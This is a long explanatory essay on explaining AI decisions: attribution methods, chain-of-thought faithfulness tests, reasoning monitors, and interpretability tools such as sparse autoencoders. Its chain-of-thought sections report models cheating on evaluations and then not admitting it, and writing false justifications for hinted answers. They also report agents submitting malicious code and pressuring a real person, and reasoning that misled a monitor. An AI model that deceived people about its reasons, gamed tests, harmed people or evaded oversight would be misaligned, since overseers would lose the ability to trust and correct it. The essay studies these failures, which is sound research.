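Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, but those from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores soon bore no relation to the original, but the outline of the bird was still visible because the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A developer who used such a map to look for faults could get much the same reassuring picture whether the network worked or had random weights.

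Later work partly revised these verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the model's weights are randomized. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the test, applying it to a newer type of image classifier, HiT, whose maps changed markedly when the weights were randomized. Passing doesn't show that a method explains the model, because a method that turned the weights directly into visual noise would also pass.

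### When methods disagree

People who use explanation methods at work often get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two said they almost always run more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where, according to one method, a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal and, according to another, it weighed against refusing.

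Krishna and colleagues applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets to see how often their explanations disagree. One measure was the share of top-ranked variables that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists that share three variables score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the variables to have the same rank or the same sign. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse for German loan applicants, whose records had 20 variables. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

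The strongest and weakest agreement between explanation methods both occurred on images. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of a photograph in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong about the model. SHAP's 0.20 and LIME's 0.25 for the applicant's debt both follow from the same four runs. Zhong observes that explanation methods draw on different evidence and answer different questions, but practitioners may not choose between them on that basis. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another group of researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The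 reason a lender gives for a refusal could therefore depend on which method its data team prefers.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make the data team's work easier, but the paper takes no position on whether the explanations are right, and methods that share a faulty assumption can agree on a wrong answer.

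### What attributions cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some attributions can be useless for the questions people use them to answer. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and the model's average output. It is linear if, whenever the inputs affect the output separately, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which is partly why people consider them reliable.

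An input's score doesn't show whether raising or lowering that input would help the applicant. Suppose a lender's model uses only debt, and gives one applicant a risk of 0.80 and applicants in general an average of 0.30. Completeness requires debt to score the difference, 0.50, however the model relates debt to risk. If risk rises steadily with debt, paying some off would help her. If risk falls with debt around her level, perhaps because the heaviest borrowers in the past were wealthy, paying some off would hurt her.

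Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen at any point and for any local behaviour, provided the model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. They treat the user as someone running a test, for example to find out whether the output rises or falls with an input. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all the models in question, that the test detects the behaviour when it is there. Specificity is the lowest probability that the test correctly reports its absence. For any test that uses only complete and linear attributions,

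specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. So the user has no guarantee of doing better than a guess.

This is a worst-case result. It does not apply to linear models, for which the attributions are correct, and attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved one input up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict the direction in which the output changed, or whether the output was especially sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad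 and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

These results are compatible with LIME's success on the book reviews, because finding the ten words that a simple model uses is easier than predicting how a neural network will respond when one input changes. But people use attributions for the harder task too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the values were not enough to support this conclusion, though it could still be true.

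Their alternative is to choose a precise question about the model and then run the model many times to answer it. Running each model about 20,000 times would catch more than 90 per cent of those that respond to a watermark covering ten pixels, with no false alarms, as long as a model's output cannot change too abruptly. The table of four loan decisions and the check on a counterfactual both come from this approach. It works regardless of the model's internal structure, but the number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of inputs that have to vary together.

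### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin doubts that better methods could solve the problem, and writes that "Explanations must be wrong." Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, the lender could use the explanation instead and would never have needed the opaque model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some applicants. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, for example, would be wrong for 100 out of every 1,000 applicants. Rudin concludes that if nobody knows which 100, nobody can trust the explanation or the opaque model.

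The inventors of the leading methods concede part of this. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the entire model, and Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Even 90 per cent agreement may be an overestimate. Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) cites an accuracy test in which the best attribution method came close to 85 per cent agreement and LIME often scored lower.

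Rudin's dilemma applies to explanations that stand in for the model across a range of cases, as LIME's linear formula does. It is weaker against explanations that describe only one part of the model's behaviour, which can be completely faithful without replacing the model. For example, "Without the missed payments, your risk would have been 0.45" is exactly true, but a lender could not use it to assess other applicants.

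The errors are also easier to find than the figure of 90 per cent suggests, because the lender has both outputs for every applicant. It can see when the imitation disagrees with the model and withhold the explanation. But when the outputs match, it cannot see whether they have the same cause. SHAP's scores always add up to the model's output when computed exactly, yet they did little better than chance at predicting how networks would behave.

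Rudin gives an example about race. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated, a second model could imitate the predictions quite accurately with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". That explanation would be false despite the matching predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a similar mistake with COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but it may not, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. This is a stronger objection than the arithmetic about 90 per cent, because it would still hold if the two models agreed 100 per cent of the time. All of these failures can occur when everyone is honest, but people can also design explanations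 to mislead.

### The comparison with scientific models

Some philosophers reply that science, including physics, depends on explanations that are strictly false, so explanations of AI models should not have to be perfectly faithful either. *Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that a simplified account of an opaque model can, at least in successful cases, help people understand its decisions the way an idealised scientific model helps them understand nature.

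Sullivan accepts the comparison but asks what makes an idealisation good. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles do not affect each other, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions make almost no difference to the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists can check this by adding corrections, and they know that they need a different law at high pressure. In 2021, a Dutch public health institute used a model of nitrogen pollution in which a false assumption did affect the answer people wanted. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

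By the same standard, SHAP's scores for the refused loan are a good idealisation for a developer who asks which problem matters more, but a bad one for the applicant's question. The scores leave out the way the two problems reinforce each other. This doesn't change the developer's answer, since the missed payments add more risk than the debt both when each is the only problem (0.25 against 0.15) and when each comes on top of the other (0.35 against 0.25). For the applicant, the omission is the difference between a refusal at 0.50 and an approval at 0.45.

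Sullivan finds that leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail as idealisations, and suggests ways to repair them. The comparison with physics is also flawed, because physicists know a lot about the limits of their laws, whereas practitioners, according to Bilodeau and colleagues, cannot tell in advance whether an attribution method will work for their task unless they already know a lot about the data and the model.

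The reply is most persuasive in research. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) points out that scientists often want to learn how a model's outputs relate to the natural world, as well as how the model works. If an attribution suggests that a certain gene matters, they can test the gene in a laboratory, so a misleading explanation wastes an experiment. A refused applicant has no such way to test an explanation and may lose a year by following misleading advice.

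Explanations that stay close to the model can strike users as opaque or arbitrary, while those that resemble human reasoning are easier to use but may have little to do with what the model did, according to *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which deals with software for spotting fake reviews. Usefulness also varies with the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations had helped people detect deceptive hotel reviews but added little when they judged whether a text was positive or negative.

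A counterfactual that the lender has checked avoids the worst of this dilemma, because it is short, usable and true of the model. But American credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and a counterfactual does not show which factors weighed most. The lender needs something like an attribution to identify them, and with an opaque model it has no general way of knowing whether the attribution is right.

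## Can a language model explain its own answers?

A language model's stated reasons explain its answer only if they are faithful to what the network computed. A lender that assesses loan applications with a language model does not need SHAP or LIME to get reasons for a refusal, because it can ask the model. Any current chatbot will write a clear, polite paragraph of reasons, and will add more if the applicant asks. These replies make chatbots look like the most explainable AI systems ever built, but they do not make the underlying network interpretable.

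### Before the answer or after it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network runs once through its layers. The software then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

When the applicant asks why the model refused her, the refusal is already part of the text the model is continuing. Its training has made it good at writing what a sensible loan officer would write next. A different model that had never assessed her could read the same file, see the refusal and write an equally convincing paragraph. The reasons may be correct, but nothing in the process ensures that they are. For example, a model that has just added two numbers may describe the method taught in schools when its network used a different one.

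Models do not reliably report their own actions, even when those actions are on record. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models in 475 cybersecurity runs each, and all five cheated, in some cases by looking up answers online. When researchers later asked about the cheating, the models' answers both described it and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

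A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is a better candidate for an explanation because the network takes this text as input when it produces the answer, so the text can affect the outcome. Developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 encourage long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. But rewarding correct answers does not reward the model for accurately describing how it reached them. The network also still takes the original question as input, so a detail in the applicant's file can influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

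### The hint test

Researchers usually cannot say what caused a model's answer, which makes it hard to check the reasons it gives. The hint test gets around this by planting a cause:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a clue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, count the clue as having influenced it.
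4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the clue.

The score is

faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the clue) / (all switched answers)

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They either gave models worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted toward the suggested ones, but their reasoning did not mention the pattern or the authority. Later tests on reasoning models found outright denials. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question and then gave the hinted answer.

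Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025) gives the best-known rates at which models acknowledge a clue that changed their answer. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the clues pointed to. The models learned to use the clues but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time, and they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports.

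These rates are low, but models without reasoning training do worse. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described a clue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

The largest replication gives higher figures again. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 questions to 12 models whose weights are public. The clues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the clue in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ran from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. It also depended on the clue:

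| Clue planted in the question | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the clue |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags around the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

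Models' explanations were most likely to mention the clues they had used when those clues suggested rule-breaking, and least likely when the clues were social pressure. A lender needs the opposite, because its chatbot is more likely to follow a loan officer's opinion in the file without mentioning it than to find a stolen answer key.

Published faithfulness rates for DeepSeek-R1 are 39, 59 and 74.8 per cent. Young attributes the gap between the first and the last to more explicit clues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The scoring method alone can also change the rate greatly. For the professor clue, the rate was 53.9 per cent when an automated judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the clue, and 97.3 per cent under a method that began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes". Apparently the models often mentioned the professor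 without presenting the professor's opinion as their reason. A single faithfulness rate is therefore of little use for judging a model unless it is reported with the clues and the scoring rule.

Young's keyword search found the clue in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the clue in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Keyword searches are crude, as the professor case shows, but that cannot account for a gap of this size. The result matters more outside the laboratory, where an applicant who reads only the answer sees the less informative of the two texts.

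### What an omission proves

The hint test counts an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such an explanation may only be incomplete. A network's computation is spread over billions of operations, and a few paragraphs of English have to leave most of them out.

They ran the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that the test classed at least 80 per cent of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same reasoning. One replaces the chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning must have mattered. In many settings, more than a fifth of the supposedly unfaithful chains of thought passed this test, and in one setting 60 per cent did. Another test trains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and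 checks whether the answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested this way contained a step that mattered.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked what happens when a model gets several attempts. If n of its answers switched to the hinted option, and the reasoning for c of those mentions the hint, the chance that a random set of k contains at least one mention is

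1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model approached 0.9 at 16 attempts. With hints in data tags or visual marks, extra attempts barely helped. They conclude that a model which sometimes mentions the professor is leaving things out for brevity, whereas one that never mentions the tags may have a deeper problem.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because this formula turns a low rate of mentions into a high percentage. If 10 of 100 switched answers mention the hint, a set of 16 has an 84 per cent chance of containing at least one that does. But the applicant receives only one explanation, so the chance that hers mentions the hint is still 10 per cent.

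They used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step, and found that part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The professor's opinion can lead the model to write arguments for C, and those arguments then help produce the answer C. The arguments are therefore not just justifications added after the decision.

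Zaman and Srivastava are right that omission and invention are different faults, but the distinction is little comfort to a refused applicant. Suppose her postcode leads the model to write harshly about her debt, and the harsh paragraph leads to the refusal. The paragraph did contribute to the decision, but as an explanation it still fails her because it leaves out her postcode, the deciding factor and the fact she would most want to know.

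Evidence also suggests that omissions are systematic. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent.

### The prediction test

A good explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in other cases. Researchers call this simulatability, though Lipton used the word in a different sense.

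To run the test, researchers show people a decision, with or without the model's explanation, and ask them to predict the model's decision on an altered version of the case. They then run the model on the altered version. The explanation's value is

(share of correct predictions with it) − (share of correct predictions without it)

In the small loan table from the attribution methods, for example, clearing the missed payments alone would get the applicant the loan, but clearing the debt alone would not. If the model writes that it refused her because of the missed payments, a reader will correctly predict the result of each change. If it writes that it refused her because of the debt, the reader will wrongly predict that clearing the debt would get her the loan. Subtracting the score readers get without the explanation matters because they can often guess from common sense that a borrower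 with fewer problems is more likely to be approved.

Chains of thought can fail such a test on ordinary questions, without any planted clue. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and gives its reasons. Anyone who believes those reasons will expect it to answer no when the question is reversed. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found that models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and changed their argument to support it. Reasoning models also did this, but less than others.

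An applicant wants to know how to get a different decision, so the prediction test is closer than the hint test to what she needs. But it covers only the changes researchers think to try. As Zaman and Srivastava note, reasoning can contain enough for a reader to reproduce the model's answer and still leave out the hint. Someone who reads an argument for C will predict C, and won't know that the answer would revert to B if the mention of the professor were deleted. The hint test is in effect a prediction test in which that deletion is always the change being tested.

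### Training a model to report on itself

If models do not report their reasons reliably, developers could try to train them to. Reasoning training already helps, judging by the gap between DeepSeek's two models, but Anthropic found that the gains from rewarding correct answers were modest and soon levelled off. Chua and Evans also found signs that some training makes models less faithful. Many developers use reward models, which score a model's text by what people are likely to prefer. These seem to make models less likely to mention what influenced them, since people tend to prefer a good argument to an admission that the model copied the professor's answer.

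Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output that follows. They measure this as mutual information:

information = (uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning) − (uncertainty after reading it)

The method needs no labelled examples and no second model to judge the reasoning, so it avoids teaching the model to please a judge. In tests on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, it improved all three. On models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

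A chain of thought can warn a reader what a model is about to do without giving the true reason. If it ends with "her debt is too high, so I will refuse her", the reader can be certain that the model will refuse, even if the debt had nothing to do with the decision.

Faithful self-report seems to require some form of introspection, an ability to report on one's own internal states beyond what an observer could work out from the same text. Language models have at least limited self-knowledge. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. But knowing that an answer is likely to be right is different from knowing what produced it. Young also cites studies that read information about an answer's correctness from a network's internal activity when the chain of thought did not contain it, so a network can hold relevant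 information about its own answer without reporting it.

AISI found a sharper conflict between report and behaviour while investigating Anthropic's Mythos 5. In an earlier test, agents running on this model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a person into accepting it. AISI replayed the situation with a summary of the events, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out, or would wrongly conclude that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Honest errors would probably have gone in both directions, so the model's reasons seem to have followed from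 its actions instead of leading to them.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Many safety researchers accept most of this and still want to keep chains of thought readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, 2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, calls for investment in monitoring them alongside other methods. The case for monitoring is strongest on hard tasks, where the paper argues that the design of today's models forces them to write out their reasoning. The network runs through a limited number of layers for each token, so a calculation with too many steps will not fit into one run. The model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. An observer who reads these results may miss things, but the model could not have done the calculation without writing them down.

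*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found that a monitor detects a model's misbehaviour better when it reads the model's chain of thought than when it sees only the model's actions. It also found that longer reasoning is usually more informative.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead the monitor. In one simulated security exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning, Exame reports. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, so this may be an unusual case. But it seems similar to the way plausible, unfaithful explanations can mislead human judges.

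It is uncertain how long hard tasks will keep forcing models to write out their reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied this at OpenAI with two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains when instructed to. Models with lower perplexity did better without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in every new model, so the loss of visible reasoning comes with ordinary progress. Some design changes had the same effect. According to draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, GPT-6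 Astra reportedly sends its results through the same layers several times before it writes a token, which would let it calculate more without writing.

Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect. The Russian business site Инк notes that in separate trials, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Wang and colleagues still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. AISI, which is outside the company, supports this view in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

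Developers and deployers have some say in how much of its reasoning a model writes out. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor. But it needs more computing power and time for each request, which gives a company with millions of requests a reason to choose the larger model.

### Giving the text to an applicant

The argument from difficulty applies poorly to loan decisions. A model can read a file with a dozen facts and produce "refuse" without writing out any reasoning first, so any reasoning it does write can leave out the deciding factor. Written reasoning also has to be more reliable for explanation than for monitoring. A monitor is useful if it catches some misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, but every refused applicant needs the reasons she is given to be correct.

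The lender may not even have the chain of thought. When *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the major developers' products in May 2026, OpenAI gave its customers only summaries of the reasoning, and several Anthropic models left it out unless the customer asked for it. A letter based on such a summary would describe the chain of thought only second-hand.

A fluent paragraph from the model is no evidence that the lender has met its duty under American credit law to give the real reasons. The lender can treat the paragraph as a guess and check it. If the letter gives missed payments as the reason, staff can remove them from the file and rerun the model several times, because it can give different answers to the same input. If the model still rejects the application, the letter is wrong. Staff should also change details that are not in the letter, such as the applicant's postcode or a loan officer's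 comment, because chains of thought tend to omit such influences.

A safer arrangement is to keep the model out of the decision. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program, which is then run to produce the answer. The program is a faithful account of the calculation, although the translation remains opaque. The method does not work for open-ended questions that cannot be turned into code, but a credit decision can be. A lender could have the model extract the facts from an application, then use a published table of points to make the decision. The model would only put the reasons from the table into a readable sentence, and a clerk could check the facts and the sentence before sending the letter.

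## How much of a large model's internals can be read?

Researchers can read parts of a large language model's internals, but not nearly enough to account for most of its outputs. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, is appealing because a model's own account of its reasoning may be false, and what researchers find inside the network does not depend on what the model writes. Even if they made the network completely interpretable, that would not by itself give a refused loan applicant an explanation.

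*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap could widen as models grow.

### Neurons

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small calculation. In the simplest kind, the neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Researchers write this last step as ReLU. One neuron is enough to build a network that reproduces the four loan decisions used earlier to test attribution methods:

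risk = 0.30 + 0.15 × debt + 0.25 × missed + 0.10 × ReLU(debt + missed − 1)

Here "debt" is 1 if the applicant has a large debt and 0 otherwise, and "missed" is 1 if she has missed payments and 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 only when she has both problems, which adds the extra 0.10 that neither problem causes alone. Anyone can read this network because its single neuron has a plain meaning.

Early research on image classifiers found neurons that were almost as clear. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes one that responded to cars, partly because it took input from neurons that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. Anthropic's researchers then found a few neurons like this in language models, but most were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

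### The superposition hypothesis

The leading explanation for these jumbled neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. The pattern that represents one concept is called an internal feature. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this example saves no neurons, but 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs.

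The saving has a cost. Suppose the network detects each concept by averaging its two neurons:

| Text mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | "Cat" | "Chair" | "Bread" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cat and chair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.75 picks out the right concept when only a cat is present, but when a cat and a chair are both present, the network also detects bread that isn't there. Superposition is therefore useful only if concepts seldom occur together, a condition researchers call sparsity. Most concepts meet this condition. For example, few texts mention both Hebrew grammar and carburettors.

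*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the effect in small artificial networks. The paper presents superposition as likely in real models too, but is much more tentative about whether the geometric patterns that features formed in the small networks also occur there. If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to look for combinations of neurons instead of studying neurons one at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

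A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for these combinations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to small language models. One of them, Pythia-70M, passes a list of 512 numbers from layer to layer for each token. Researchers call such a list an activation. The autoencoder rewrites it in two steps:

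c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The activation is x. The first step turns it into strengths c, one for each candidate feature, using a table of weights M and offsets b. The second step multiplies each feature's pattern f by its strength and adds up the results, giving a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts M and b to minimise the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + α × (|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second adds a penalty for each feature used, equal to α times the feature's strength. In the cat-and-chair example, describing the activation (2, 1, 1) neuron by neuron takes strengths of 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4. Describing it with the "cat" and "chair" patterns, each scaled to length 1, takes two strengths of 1.41, which add up to 2.83. Both descriptions are exact, but the one using patterns has the smaller penalty.

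*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that without a sparsity penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating out any meaningful features. If the penalty is too high, the reconstruction loses information. Researchers still use this loss, which combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, for example in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

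The autoencoder finds patterns but does not name them, so Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and describe the feature. The language model then used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. For the first five features in one layer, the scores ran from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for the number 5. On average, the features scored higher than single neurons or the patterns that older statistical methods found, but this advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

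A label based on where a feature is active does not show that the model uses the feature. Researchers get much better evidence by changing the feature inside the running model and checking whether the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was to make the model less likely to write "s" next, as in "let's". Anthropic researchers instead amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Amodei recalls that the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

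Existing maps of models' features are incomplete. Amodei reports more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at 3 per cent or less. Labels can also oversimplify what a feature responds to. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that seemed to mean "God" could be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, and different teams mapping the same model got different results. Barez and colleagues list further faults, including duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

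### Attribution graphs

A list of features is like a list of parts. To find out how the parts work together, Anthropic's researchers draw attribution graphs, which trace the steps from one input to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons, built from features that are seldom active. It works much like a sparse autoencoder, but learns to reproduce what the neurons in each layer output.
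2. Run the original model on one prompt and add correction terms wherever the replacement gets a layer wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one.
4. Remove the features and links that contribute little to the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change the features in the original model to test whether the graph is right.

The strength of a link in step 3 is

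(activity of the earlier feature) × (weight connecting it to the later feature)

The links into a feature in the graph add up to its total input, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each source contributed. This works because they treat attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as fixed. As a result, the graph shows what information moved but not why.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised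 the sentence would have had no Texas step to change. The graph also showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route was only part of the calculation.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers with the model's explanation of its method. They found that, for 36 + 59, it worked on the size of the answer and its last digit at the same time, by separate routes.

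One route estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other route calculates only the last digit, but does so exactly. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

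Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing features in the original model. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. The approximate route was mostly unaffected, as expected from the graph. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, while the same logic would give 92. The separation into two routes seems real, although the graph leaves out some details of the calculation.

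The table entry for 6 and 9 also turned up in texts with no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because the journal's year of publication is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The citation doesn't show that the model is adding, so the researchers could see this only by examining the model's internals.

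They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same parallel routes as before, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations but learned to do them by a separate process that nobody designed.

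The carrying explanation gives a correct way to reach 95, so it would help a child learning addition. It justifies the answer but does not describe what caused it.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is their own judgement of a tool they built, and most of the examples they describe are short questions. A loan file is much longer, and Ameisen and colleagues report that even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links.

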